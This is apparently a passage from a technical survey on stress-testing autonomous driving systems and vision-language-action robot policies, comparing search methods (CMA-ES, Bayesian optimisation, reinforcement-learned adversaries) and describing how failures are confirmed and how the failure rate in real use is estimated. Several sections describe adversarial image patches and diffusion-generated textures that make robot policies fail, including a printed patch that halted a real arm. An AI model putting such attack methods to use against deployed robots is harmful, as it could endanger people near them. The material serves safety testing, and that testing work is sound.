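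How the tester describes a scenario can matter more than the search method. In *Realistic Safety-critical Scenarios Search for Autonomous Driving System via Behavior Tree*, Zhang, Ming and colleagues (2023) describe traffic as a sequence of behaviours such as "cruise" and "change lane". A car that cuts in to avoid roadworks can then be described with only four numbers: its initial gap to the tested car, its distance from the roadworks when it changes lane, how long the manoeuvre takes and its final speed. KING used 160 numbers for each car. With four, Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES are both practical again, but the search can't find a crash that depends on a swerve halfway through the lane change.

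There is little evidence that genetic algorithms are the best choice for discrete problems. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) tried to find as many dangerous scenarios as possible for the driving system Baidu Apollo. Varying four quantities in fixed steps gave 60,480 scenarios in which the car ahead slows down. A local search that changed part of a scenario, and sometimes accepted a less dangerous one to avoid getting stuck, found 84% of the dangerous scenarios. A genetic algorithm and random testing found far fewer.

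### A disturbance at every time step

CMA-ES chooses all the disturbances before a run starts. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning chooses them one at a time and can react to what has happened so far. For example, it can learn to brake whenever the tested car gets close, however long the run lasts. Such a rule can be much simpler than a list of 3,000 separate values.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses this idea to look for the most likely failure. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the adversary picks a disturbance at each time step, and the simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the system has failed. If each step's reward is the logarithm of this probability, the total reward is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the failing run with the highest total is the most likely failure. CMA-ES could use the same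 total as part of its score, but it would get only one number per run, with no information about which step affected the result.

The method usually needs many runs for training. It also needs a simulator that the tester can control step by step, though the 2018 version can work by controlling only the simulator's random seeds. The method's results are mixed. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated a study in which a search that used reinforcement learning had beaten random testing. The advantage disappeared after they fixed a flaw in how the study measured collisions. They then designed a new agent that did beat random testing.

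*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that a trained adversary is also tied to the system it trained against. Other searches have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found traffic by attacking a simple imitation planner, but that traffic made P3 collide in 6.8% of scenes, less often than the original traffic did. When Seyam and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive on scenes found against a different planner, its collision rate fell by 6.7 points instead of 18.3. Testers should therefore repeat the search when the policy changes, whichever method they use.

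### Following the gripper

A recorded path can show the search which way to go even without a gradient. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, looked for scenes in which a VLA does something dangerous, such as picking up a knife. They ran the policy in a normal LIBERO scene, recorded where the gripper went, and put a hazardous object in a place where the gripper had travelled or closed. Then they ran the policy again. If nothing unsafe happened, they moved the object from its position p towards a point x* on the gripper's new path:

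$$p \leftarrow p + \alpha\, \frac{x^* - p}{\lVert x^* - p \rVert}$$

For a collision, x* is the point where the gripper came closest to the object. For an unwanted grasp, it is the nearest point where the gripper closed. The step α was one centimetre, and the program halved it whenever the new position was physically impossible. The object moved only horizontally, so the search had two parameters. This method moves the object after every run, while CMA-ES with its default population needs six runs in two dimensions to move its mean once.

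Within 10 iterations, the search triggered unsafe behaviour in 64.9% of trials with OpenVLA, the lowest rate among six policies, and in 95.5% with π0.5, the highest. Repetition probably explains part of this success, because the search stops at the first unsafe run and a policy that acts partly at random gets several chances to fail. When Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 once in each scene, it behaved unsafely in 57.0% of the starting scenes and 59.3% of the scenes the search had found with it. Most of the danger to π0.5 therefore came from having an object in the gripper's way, as the starting scenes already did. Moving the object made more difference for OpenVLA-OFT.

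Zhang and colleagues sorted the unsafe runs into four groups to see whether the policies were still working on the task when they caused harm. A run was a success if the policy completed the task, an attempt if it touched at least one object the task required but didn't finish, and a collapse if it touched none of them. The fourth group held all other outcomes. For all six policies, most unsafe runs were successes or attempts and few were collapses, so the hazard rarely made the policy abandon the task.

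Policies that were better at their tasks were also more often unsafe. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of the normal tasks, and the search triggered unsafe behaviour in 90.5% of its trials. For OpenVLA, the figures were 76.5% and 64.9%. A policy that reliably reaches for the bowl will also hit whatever is in the way. The method suits hazards that block the gripper's path, but that path can't be used to decide where to put a lamp.

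### Choosing a method

The limits in this table are rules of thumb. Whatever the method, a small random batch should come first.

| Test parameters | Cost per run | Noise | Access needed | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, failures common | Low enough for a few dozen runs | Any | Run and score | Random sampling |
| Up to about 10 | High, 50 to 200 runs in total | Low or moderate | Run and score | Bayesian optimisation |
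| About 5 to 100, continuous | Moderate, several hundred runs or more | Moderate, with a larger population | Run and score | CMA-ES |
| Mostly categories | Moderate, several hundred runs or more | Low or moderate | Run and score | Genetic algorithm or local search |
| Hundreds, continuous | Moderate, about 100 runs | Low | Derivatives of the part that causes the failure | Partial gradient |
| A disturbance at every time step | Low, thousands of runs or more | Moderate or high | Control of each step | Reinforcement-learned adversary |
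| Position of one hazardous object | High, about 10 runs | Moderate, with reruns | The robot's recorded path | Move the object towards the path |

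## Searching over camera images

A VLA observes the scene mainly through its cameras, so a tester might search directly for images that make the policy fail, instead of varying the lamps and bowls in the scene. The test parameters would then be the pixel values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, has three colour values per pixel, so n = 150,528. The largest search in the traffic comparison varied 640 numbers, and the CMA-ES searches on VLAs varied 25 or fewer.

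### What 150,528 parameters cost

A covariance matrix for that many parameters has about 11.3 billion free entries, which take up about 90 GB in double precision. A large server can hold them, but CMA-ES could not practically learn them, because with the default population, which is 39 here, renewing most of the matrix would take about a billion generations.

Rankings also carry little information. Ten candidates can be ranked in 10! = 3.6 million ways, so one ranking provides at most about 22 bits. If the policy fails only when every colour value shifts slightly in the right direction, up or down, then describing that pattern takes 150,528 bits, one for each value. The search would need at least 6,900 generations of ten rollouts, even if every ranking provided the full 22 bits. Real failures are rarely so specific. If one pattern in a thousand makes the policy fail, about 10 bits are enough,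 and random sampling would also find one quickly. The difficulty of an image search therefore depends heavily on how common the failing images are.

The rollouts take the most time. Even in the best case, a simple round peak, an evolution strategy needs ten evaluations per parameter to get about 12 times closer to the top. For the image, that is 1.5 million rollouts, which would take one simulator more than 500 days at 30 seconds each.

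A better algorithm can't remove this growth if it only compares scores. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, prove a lower bound for smooth functions with a single optimum. After T comparisons, the expected error on the hardest such function is at least

$$c_1\, e^{-c_2 T/n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ don't depend on T or n. Each halving of the error therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to n. This bound assumes that every comparison is equally reliable. With noisy rollouts, two scenes are harder to rank the closer their true scores are, and for normally distributed noise the bound becomes a multiple of √(n/T). Halving the error then takes four times as many comparisons.

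Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES on Locally Strongly Convex and Lipschitz Smooth*, bound the convergence rate of the simplest evolution strategy, which tries one random change at a time and keeps it if the score is no worse. With n parameters, its distance to the optimum shrinks in the long run by a factor of at best e^(−1/n) per evaluation, so getting ten times closer takes at least 58 evaluations with 25 parameters and 347,000 with the image. Their guaranteed rate gets worse as the function curves more sharply in some directions than in others. For quadratic functions, *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021) gives upper and lower bounds on the rate that depend on n in the same way.

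These results measure how fast a search converges to a single optimum. A tester who needs only one failure can stop much earlier, which is how the first image attacks with CMA-ES succeeded.

### Two early attacks on image classifiers

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) used CMA-ES to find small changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. The search used only the classifier's label. It varied 784 pixels for handwritten digits, 1,024 for small colour photographs and 1,600 for traffic signs. It tested four candidates in each of 180 generations, for a total of 720 queries per picture. It ranked mislabelled candidates above the rest, and ordered each group by closeness to the original picture. The search succeeded for every digit and photograph and for 97.3% of the traffic signs.

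CMA-ES needs only a ranking of the candidates, which a person can supply. In another version, the program showed a user the mislabelled candidates, and the user picked those that looked most like the original. With 20 candidates per generation, three rounds of picking five were enough. Salamati and colleagues also asked 20 people to make such choices. On average, one person's five picks differed from the group's by 0.73 pictures, while those made by a formula based on pixel differences differed by 1.18.

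The 720 queries were fewer than one per pixel, and under the default formulas CMA-ES would have replaced less than 0.1% of its starting covariance matrix. The search probably worked because wrong labels were easy to find, so it only had to shrink a change that already produced one. A version with three parameters, which darkened the red, green and blue across the whole picture, also fooled the classifier every time, but it changed the photographs by 17% on average, compared with 1% for the pixel search.

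In *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) attacked a classifier whose input has 268,203 values. Neighbouring pixels tend to affect a classifier in similar ways, so they divided the picture into square tiles and changed all the pixels in a tile by the same amount, up to 5% of the full range. Their grids had 30 or 50 tiles, apparently per side, so the larger grid would have 2,500 tiles, or 7,500 values if each colour varies separately. Unlike Salamati and colleagues, they used the classifier's numerical output for each label, which gave the search a graded score.

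In the easier test, any wrong label counted and the limit was 10,000 queries. In the harder one, the classifier had to give a particular wrong label within 100,000 queries. With 50 tiles, the results were:

| Search | Any wrong label | Average queries | Chosen wrong label | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, full matrix | 99.2% | 630 | 100% | 6,662 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal matrix | 98.7% | 623 | 94.0% | 6,768 |
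| One change at a time, heavy-tailed steps | 97.3% | 510 | 83.2% | 9,789 |

If each query were a 30-second rollout, the CMA-ES searches would take about five hours and more than two days per picture. Part of the success in the easier test came from the tiles. Meunier and colleagues found that a single random tiled pattern often fooled the classifier, and one of their searches needed a median of only 20 queries.

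### Why a policy is harder to attack than a classifier

A classifier labels one picture, but a policy can receive 280 pictures from each camera in a 280-step rollout. If the tester changes every frame separately, the search has 42 million parameters per camera. It also has to fix all the changes before the rollout, even though early changes affect how the robot moves and therefore what the camera sees later. The only real threat this search represents is someone tampering with the camera feed.

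Adding the same change to every frame keeps n at 150,528. Like dirt on the lens, the change stays in the same part of the image wherever the camera points. A pattern on a tablecloth instead shrinks, tilts and disappears behind the gripper as the camera and the arm move, so the program has to attach the pattern to the scene and redraw it for every frame.

*UniTexture* (2026) describes how to do this for the surface of one object. Each recorded frame comes with the camera's settings, the object's position and orientation, and a mask of the pixels that the object covers. The program renders the object with the same texture every time and pastes the result into each frame. *RefCloth* (2026) applies one fixed texture to a background cloth, without moving any task objects or cameras.

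Recorded frames become out of date once the texture changes what the robot does, so *Beyond the Patch* (2026) runs short new rollouts as the texture develops to collect the robot's current views. *Tex3D* (2026) gives extra weight to the frames that matter more, such as the start of a grasp or a lift, which it detects from how quickly an image network's features change. *UniTexture*, *RefCloth* and *Beyond the Patch* show how to attach a texture to a scene, but they all use gradients from a policy, so they provide no evidence that an evolution strategy could find such a texture.

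The second difficulty is that most changes to pixels don't correspond to any physical change in the scene. If a scene has 25 parameters, small changes to them can alter the image in at most 25 independent directions. Only about 1.3% of the length of a random change to all 150,528 values falls within those directions. If a pixel search finds a pattern of coloured specks that causes a failure, the engineer learns that the network is sensitive to such patterns, but not whether any lamp, camera position or arrangement of bowls would cause the same failure.

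### Smaller covariance matrices

The most direct remedy is to store less of the covariance matrix. Sep-CMA-ES, which Raymond Ros and Hansen introduced in 2008, keeps only the diagonal. For the image, the diagonal has 150,528 numbers, which fit in about a megabyte. Sep-CMA-ES can also learn the diagonal much faster than a full matrix, because it has far fewer numbers to learn.

But the ellipse's axes then stay parallel to the parameter axes, so the search can account for one pixel mattering more than another, but not for two neighbouring pixels needing to change together. In the harder test by Meunier and colleagues, this restriction lowered the success rate from 100% to 94%, although the full matrix took much longer to compute.

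Two other variants keep some of the joint directions. VkD-CMA represents the matrix as

$$C = D\,(I + V V^{\mathsf T})\,D$$

where D is diagonal and V has only k columns. Ten columns for the image would bring the total to about 1.7 million numbers. LM-CMA stores no matrix at all. It keeps a few dozen vectors from the search's recent path and builds each new random step from them. VkD-CMA loses any joint directions beyond the k it stores, and LM-CMA loses those that its few stored vectors can't represent.

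All three reduce the computation per generation without making each generation more informative. The lower bound of Jamieson and colleagues still applies, because it holds for any search that relies on comparisons. These methods are useful when a problem has thousands of parameters and an evaluation takes milliseconds. If every evaluation is a rollout, the simulator remains the bottleneck.

### Estimating a gradient from samples

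A natural evolution strategy with a fixed circular cloud works much like the method of Salimans and colleagues. It stores no covariance matrix and estimates the gradient by averaging random noise patterns, weighted by their losses. If the loss rises steadily in one direction, the cosine of the angle between the estimate from K samples and the true gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{n + K}}$$

For the whole image, 39 samples give a cosine of 0.016 and 2,048 samples give 0.12. The estimate is still useful if the search can run many steps, but each step uses thousands of evaluations.

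Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried this on OpenVLA with a patch that covers a small part of the camera image. They avoided running a rollout for every sample. Instead, they pasted each candidate patch into frames recorded from earlier rollouts, asked the policy for its next action, and measured how far this was from an action they had chosen, such as staying still. One patch took 100 updates with 2,048 queries each. That would be 71 days of 30-second rollouts, but a single query for an action is much faster. Only the finished patch went through complete rollouts, with these failure rates:

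| Patch | How the search got its direction | Failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% |
| Ordinary picture | No search | 39.5% |
| Pixels | Estimated from samples | 42.3% |
| Pixels | Exact gradient | 99.8% |
| Latent space of an image generator | Estimated from samples | 86.0% |
| Latent space of an image generator | Exact gradient | 100% |

After 204,800 queries, the gradient-free pixel search produced a patch hardly more harmful than an ordinary picture. Pixel patches that almost always make the policy fail do exist, because a search using the exact gradient found them.

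Besides the number of pixels, OpenVLA's discrete actions may be another reason. A patch that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image has about 7,500 values. If the loss rose steadily, 2,048 samples would estimate the gradient fairly well, with a cosine of 0.46 between the estimate and the true gradient. But because OpenVLA chooses its actions from a discrete set, faint noise on a patch may often leave the action unchanged. The samples then all get the same loss and provide no information about the gradient. The exact-gradient search avoids this problem because it uses the probabilities that the network assigns to each action, which change smoothly.

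### Tiles and smooth waves

Tiling reduces n. If a 224 by 224 image is divided into an 8 by 8 grid of tiles, with one value per tile for each of the three colours, there are 192 values to search. A full covariance matrix is then easy to store, but ten evaluations per parameter still take 16 hours at 30 seconds per rollout. The tester can also build the image change from smooth waves and vary only the strengths of the lowest-frequency ones. With 64 wave patterns per colour, n is again 192.

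Both methods depend on the policy reacting to broad changes in colour or brightness. Neither can produce a thin scratch or small lettering. Unlike slow waves, tiles have sharp edges, which may cause failures by themselves. If the change is the same in every frame, it stays in one place in the image, like dirt on the lens. A tester can avoid this by putting the tiles or waves on a surface in the simulator.

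### Searching inside an image generator

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. An evolution strategy can vary the latent vector instead of the pixels. Most latent vectors produce pictures with recognisable shapes and textures, so the search wastes few candidates on coloured noise.

Han and colleagues used a diffusion model, which starts from a noisy picture and removes the noise step by step. They added noise to the latent vector of an ordinary picture and had the model remove it. After each step, they used 2,048 samples to estimate how to change the vector so that the robot's action moved towards the chosen one. They also kept pulling the vector back towards the path it would have taken without the attack, to keep the patch natural-looking. This raised the failure rate to 86%, with the same number of queries that had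 almost no effect in pixel space. Changing a latent vector alters whole shapes and colours, which are probably more likely than faint specks to change the robot's action.

The number of samples mattered much more when searching the latent space than when searching pixels. In one comparison, raising it from 128 to 2,048 per update increased the latent search's failure rate from 49% to 100%, while the pixel search's rate stayed between 40% and 48%. Han and colleagues also printed a patch and placed it in front of a real arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch was in view and resumed when they removed it.

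*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used complete rollouts during the search, so it tests evolution strategies on a policy's images more directly. A diffusion model turned latent vectors of 16,384 numbers into textures of 512 by 512 pixels, meant to pass for something like a tablecloth. The program rescaled every latent vector to a length of 128, which is typical of random normal vectors with that many numbers, the kind of input a diffusion model normally starts from.

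They compared two evolution strategies with their own method, which trains a network to propose promising latent vectors. One strategy searched the full latent space, and the other searched a compressed version with 128 dimensions. The table shows how often π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT failed with the texture in LIBERO runs they had completed with a plain colour instead.

| Texture | Parameters searched | Failed runs |
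|---|---|---|
| Random natural textures | – | 19.7% |
| Evolution strategy, compressed space | 128 | 31.7% |
| Evolution strategy, full latent space | 16,384 | 33.8% |
| Learned proposals | 128 | 57.9% |

Both evolution strategies beat random textures, but reducing the number of parameters 128-fold did not help, probably because the search was too short for the difference to matter. The search had a budget of 30. If this means 30 rounds of about four textures each, as in Xia and colleagues' own method, CMA-ES with its default population would complete only four to seven generations.

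The learned proposals did much better, but the network had already learned from 200 rollouts in an earlier search, which the budget of 30 doesn't include. The method also used the policy's attention maps, so it didn't treat the policy as a black box. In a separate test with only three rounds, the method caused failures in 33.3% of runs with the earlier training and in none without it. After 24 rounds, the figures were 37.0% and 29.6%. Much of the advantage on a small budget therefore came from the earlier rollouts, though a tester who attacks the same policy many times can still benefit from them.

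Xia and colleagues placed every texture in the same upper-left region of the image. For a stationary camera, this is similar to a flat object lying in one place, as long as nothing passes in front of it. But a real tablecloth would move across the image from a camera on the robot's wrist. These results therefore apply more to stickers on a lens than to tablecloths.

A generator also limits what the search can find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses CMA-ES with 50 candidates per generation to search a generator's latent space for images that reveal how vision networks respond. It uses an older generator because newer ones impose strong assumptions about how a picture should look. The tester can restrict the search further by varying only the generator's text prompt. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a genetic algorithm that picks combinations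 of prompt words, which an image generator then turns into hazardous traffic scenes. Such a search can include fog and a fallen tree in the prompt, but it has little control over where the tree lies.

### Letting the renderer make the images

The searches over lamps, cameras and objects in the earlier sections are also searches over images. They vary a few physical parameters, such as the two to four in each *Eva-VLA* search, and the simulator uses them to render every image the policy sees. Shadows and reflections therefore move correctly from frame to frame, as far as the simulator models them, and every failing image corresponds to a scene the tester can describe.

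The same idea works for other sensors. In *AdvSim*, Wang and colleagues edited the tested car's recorded laser scans to match each new path of the nearby vehicle. Their program deleted the vehicle's points from each scan, filled the gap with simulated background, inserted the vehicle at its new position and removed the points that it now hid. The tested car's path stayed fixed in these scans, which saved time because the program could reuse the background. However, the scans don't show what the car would have detected if it had braked or swerved in response.

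*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) uses this approach to find hard training images while a vision model is still learning. Several CMA-ES searches vary the parameters of a program that generates scenes, and they score each scene by how badly the model does on it. Because the model keeps improving, a scene that is hard now may soon be easy. Each search therefore combines two generations before updating its distribution, which keeps it from narrowing too quickly around a weakness that is about to disappear. The method also restarts the weakest searches at regular intervals and always includes some random scenes. It scores single images, so a version for robot policies would need far more computation.

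A tester who has gradients for only part of the system can use CMA-ES for the rest. *BadWorld* uses CMA-ES to search over camera paths, with three numbers per time step. It collects the worst paths from the whole search in a pool, then uses gradient steps to look for a change to the input image that works against those paths. CMA-ES can learn which camera movements to combine, such as a steady pan with a forward zoom, while the gradient steps adjust the many pixels. For a robot policy with public weights, a tester could similarly use CMA-ES to choose where a poster hangs and gradients to choose its pattern, but would need a differentiable way to draw the poster in each frame.

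Searching over a renderer's parameters cannot reveal failures that depend on effects the simulator lacks, such as motion blur, dust or worn paint. Each effect takes only a few more parameters to add, so adding them is usually a better use of the tester's time than searching over raw pixels.

### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

Each of these remedies restricts the search to a small part of the space of images. Even trying every setting of 25 scene parameters would produce a set of images with zero volume in the 150,528-dimensional image space. A search that finds no failure in those scenes is evidence only about them. Extending the result to other images requires assuming that the policy behaves similarly on them, which is risky because small stickers and textures can defeat these policies.

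In Xia and colleagues' tests on one group of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 completed 29 runs with the plain colour. It also completed all 29 with a patch from UPA-RFAS, an existing attack that optimises patches without an image generator. With the textures from the diffusion model, it failed in 6 of the 29. A tester who had tried only UPA-RFAS might have wrongly concluded that patches don't affect the policy on these tasks.

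An unsuccessful search may also have missed failures within its own search space. The pixel search by Han and colleagues left OpenVLA almost as reliable as an ordinary picture did, but the exact gradient found pixel patches that made it fail nearly every time. When a policy's weights are available, a gradient attack on the parameters that were searched is a useful check on a search that found nothing. If the attack succeeds, the policy was not robust to those changes, and the evolution strategy missed the failures because of its budget or its score.

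## Confirming a failure and saying what it shows

The highest-scoring scenes in a search log need checking before anyone acts on them. The tester first reruns them with new random seeds, because this takes little compute and removes many of the candidates. The tester then confirms that the task was possible, rules out a simulator fault, varies the parameters around each scene and, where it is safe, sets the scene up on a real robot.

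### Rerunning the worst scenes

Suppose a log holds 800 scenes that ran four times each, and the policy truly fails in 25% of rollouts in every one. The chance that a scene shows at least three failures is

$$4 \times 0.25^3 \times 0.75 + 0.25^4 = 0.051$$

so about 40 of the 800 will look severe, although none is worse than the others. Now add 20 scenes in which the policy truly fails 80% of the time. About 16 of them will also show at least three failures, and four runs per scene are too few to tell them from the other 40. Twenty fresh runs of each are enough:

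| | True failure rate 25% | True failure rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in the log | 800 | 20 |
| At least 3 failures in 4 runs | 41 | 16 |
| Also at least 11 failures in 20 fresh runs | 0.2 | 16 |

Five failures in 20 fresh runs give a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 49% for the true failure rate, and 16 failures give 56 to 94%. The tester can't add the original four runs to the 20, because the scene was chosen for the policy's poor results in them. Reporting only the highest failure rate from the retests introduces the same bias, but less of it. If the true failure rate is 80% in all 16 bad scenes, the highest retest rate will average about 94%.

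Retesting 57 scenes 20 times each takes 1,140 runs, about a third of what the search used. The tester can reduce this by running each scene five times first and dropping the scenes that fail at most once. This removes 63% of the false alarms and fewer than 1% of the truly bad scenes. The final estimate should use only the 15 later runs.

Both the simulator and the policy affect how much results change between runs. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 driving scenarios ten times each in CARLA, after ruling out randomness in the driving network. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of safety violations differed between runs. At one junction, depending on the run, the car passed safely, got stuck, hit another car, or got stuck and then hit several vehicles. A simpler simulator, MetaDrive,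 gave consistent results in every scenario.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators*, Amini and colleagues (2023) found that 240 of 1,000 lane-keeping tests in the BeamNG simulator failed when each test ran once, and 669 failed when the worst of ten runs counted. Keeping the worst run finds more failures, but the higher count doesn't show how often each test fails.

### Was the task possible, and did the simulator work?

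A reference controller can show that a task was possible. In WorldFailBench, Zhang and colleagues compared failures only on RoboTwin scenes that an expert planner had solved. One success is enough to show that a task can be done, but a planner may fail at a possible task because it plans poorly. If the planner fails, having a person steer the simulated arm by hand is a useful second attempt.

Watching a replay catches the most obvious simulator faults. In the scenario whose results varied most, Osikowicz and colleagues saw the car drive through a street barrier because of a software bug. Such faults may be rare. Amini and colleagues watched reruns of 40 tests with varying scores and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In the other 39, the car or the traffic behaved differently from run to run. A tester who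 discards every failure that doesn't recur in every rerun will therefore miss real weaknesses.

Some simulator faults build up during a long search. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that, during a search on the driving system Baidu Apollo, the simulator became slower and less responsive after many tests, and many failures were not fully reproducible. Retests should therefore run in a freshly started simulator. For a robot arm, it also helps to let the objects settle before the policy starts and to repeat the run with a shorter physics time step. If a bowl tips over only with the longer step, the failure probably comes from how the simulator handles contact.

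Rerunning a failure in a second simulator is a stronger check. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows one lane-keeping model driving the same road in three simulators. The car reaches its destination in all three but takes different paths, and its driving counts as a failure in only two of them. When simulators agree on a failure, it is less likely to come from a fault in one of them, but disagreement doesn't show which simulator is right.

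### Which parameters cause the failure

A failure scene found by searching over 25 parameters usually differs from the normal scene in all of them, though perhaps only two or three matter to the failure. To find those, the tester can set half of the parameters back to normal and rerun the policy. If it still fails, the reset parameters weren't needed for the failure, and the tester continues with the rest. If it succeeds, at least one of the reset parameters was needed, and the tester tries resetting a smaller group.

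This is the idea behind delta debugging, a standard method for cutting a failing software test down to the parts that matter. The method assumes that a test gives the same result every time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts it to systems with random results, including the VLA GR00T N1.7 on five simulated robot tasks, three of them from LIBERO. The adapted version shortens failing runs instead of resetting scene parameters. It tries each cut with a single run, checks promising results with 30 runs, and undoes the cut if the original failure no longer recurs as it did before. On the three longest VLA tasks, this was significantly faster than doing 30 runs after every cut. The shortened tests also reproduced the failure more often than the originals did, apparently because the removed parts had added randomness.

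Once testers know which parameter matters, they can sweep it to find where the failure begins. In one WorldFailBench task, moving a cup from 20 to 24 cm away from its original position lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Zhang and colleagues first looked for such drops with only ten runs per scene. With so few runs, if a policy truly succeeds half the time in both scenes, its measured rates will still differ by 30 points or more in 26% of comparisons. When they remeasured their pairs of scenes with fresh seeds, they therefore kept even those where the difference shrank or reversed.

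The tester should also find out how precisely the scene must be set up for the failure to occur. If a person can place a bowl to within a centimetre, the tester can draw 20 scenes at random within a centimetre of the failure and run the policy once in each. If 15 runs fail, the failure should appear on a real robot, but if only two fail, it probably requires more precise placement than a person can manage by hand.

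### How well predicted failures match real ones

Goel and colleagues used printed plugs to reproduce simulated failures on a real arm. Such a trial should alternate between the normal scene and the one where the policy fails, so that gripper wear affects both equally.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predicted failures without a physics simulator. They took photographs from the start of normal runs and used an image generator to change the lighting or the table's colour, or to add objects or a person. For each edited photograph, they measured how far the policy's internal representation was from those of normal photographs. They set a distance threshold so that the share of normal photographs beyond it matched the policy's normal failure rate. The predicted failure rate was the share of edited photographs beyond the same threshold.

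They then ran two policies on a real arm under 12 changed conditions, in more than 500 trials. For the two policies, the rank correlations between predicted and real success rates across the conditions were 0.8 and 0.7, and the predicted rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points. With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of up to 9 points, so the 10-point error is about as low as such a test can show. The predictions also distinguished between changes whose effects are hard to judge by eye. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres lowered one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing near the table made little difference. The method can't predict failures whose cause isn't visible in the image, such as a heavier object.

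The 12 conditions were chosen by hand. A search that maximised the predicted failure rate would tend to select conditions where the prediction is too high, so its predictions would probably be less accurate than those for the 12. The same applies to a search in any simulator.

Most other recent evidence concerns average performance. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates for four kinds of policy on three tasks. Scores from the learned simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also closely matched those from a real robot, though they were slightly higher. The 20 starting scenes per task in that test came from the simulator's training distribution, whereas a failure search deliberately moves away from ordinary scenes. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a world model ranked eight policies in almost the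 same order as a real-world leaderboard.

World models are less reliable at predicting how policies fail. Zhang and colleagues compared six of them with a real humanoid robot that swept up rubbish and collected clothes. The models' estimates of how often the robot chose a wrong step or carried out a right one badly were off by an average of 9 to 24 points. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause, which is that its baseline world models often showed failed grasps as successful. Its training method reduced the average difference between success rates in the world model and in an ordinary simulator from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

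### From the worst scene to the failure rate in use

Neither the failure rate in the worst scene nor the average over the search log is the failure probability in use. Suppose the lamp is low in 1% of real use, and the policy then fails 80% of the time, against 1% otherwise. The true failure probability is 1.8%. A search that has learned to prefer low lamps might leave this log:

| Lamp | Share of real use | Runs in the log | Failures | Weight per run |
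|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 900 | 720 | 0.011 |
| Any other height | 99% | 100 | 1 | 9.9 |

The plain average is 72%. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each run a weight, its probability in real use p(θ) divided by its probability in the search q(θ):

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{policy fails at } \theta_i\}\, \frac{p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}, \qquad \theta_i \sim q$$

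The estimate here is (720 × 0.011 + 1 × 9.9)/1,000, or 1.8%. More than half of it comes from a single failure under an ordinary lamp. Without that failure the estimate would be 0.8%, and with a second one it would be 2.8%. Drawing 1,000 scenes directly from real use would have given a standard error of 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.0. Importance sampling helps when the extra runs go where nearly all the failures are. If the policy never failed under other lamps, the estimate from the weighted log would have a standard error of 0.02 points, against 0.28 for direct sampling.

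The log of a CMA-ES search is poorly suited to this correction. The density q is known in each generation, but once the sampling distribution has narrowed, the search almost never samples the rest of the space, and the rare runs there get very large weights. Mirroring or repairing candidates also changes q. A better approach is to use the search only to locate failures, then draw new scenes from a fixed mixture, half from p and half from distributions concentrated around the confirmed failures. No weight can then exceed 2, because the mixture's density is at least half of p everywhere.

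The ideal q would contain only failures, in proportion to their probability in real use. Every run would carry the same weight, and the estimate would have no error. But constructing this q exactly requires already knowing P_fail. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer approximated it for traffic by computing the chance of a crash from each state, working backwards from the crashes. Their method found more failures than the baselines, but it has to combine solutions for pairs of cars because the number of states grows too fast to solve for all the cars at once.

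A tester who wants the most likely failure only needs to change the score. Corso and colleagues describe two ways to do this in their survey. One uses the ordinary loss until a run fails and then ranks the failures by p(θ). The other adds a multiple of p(θ) to the loss throughout. The first suits CMA-ES, which needs only a ranking, but with noisy rollouts a likely scene can rank first after a single chance failure. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer point out that it doesn't necessarily explore the range of possible failures. Finding the most likely failure doesn't give an estimate of P_fail, because many unlikely failures can have a higher total probability than the most likely one.

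All these methods depend on p. If low lamps actually occur in 2% of real use instead of 1%, their contribution to P_fail doubles.

### When the search finds nothing

If a CMA-ES search finds no failure, the tester can conclude only that this optimiser, with this score and this budget, found none in this set of conditions. Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system's safety grows as further sampling finds no failure. That holds for samples spread over the whole space, but the last thousand runs of a converged search may all test nearly the same scene. To bound the failure probability P_fail, the tester can set aside part of the budget for scenes drawn from p. If 300 such runs produce no failure, P_fail is below 1% with 95% confidence.

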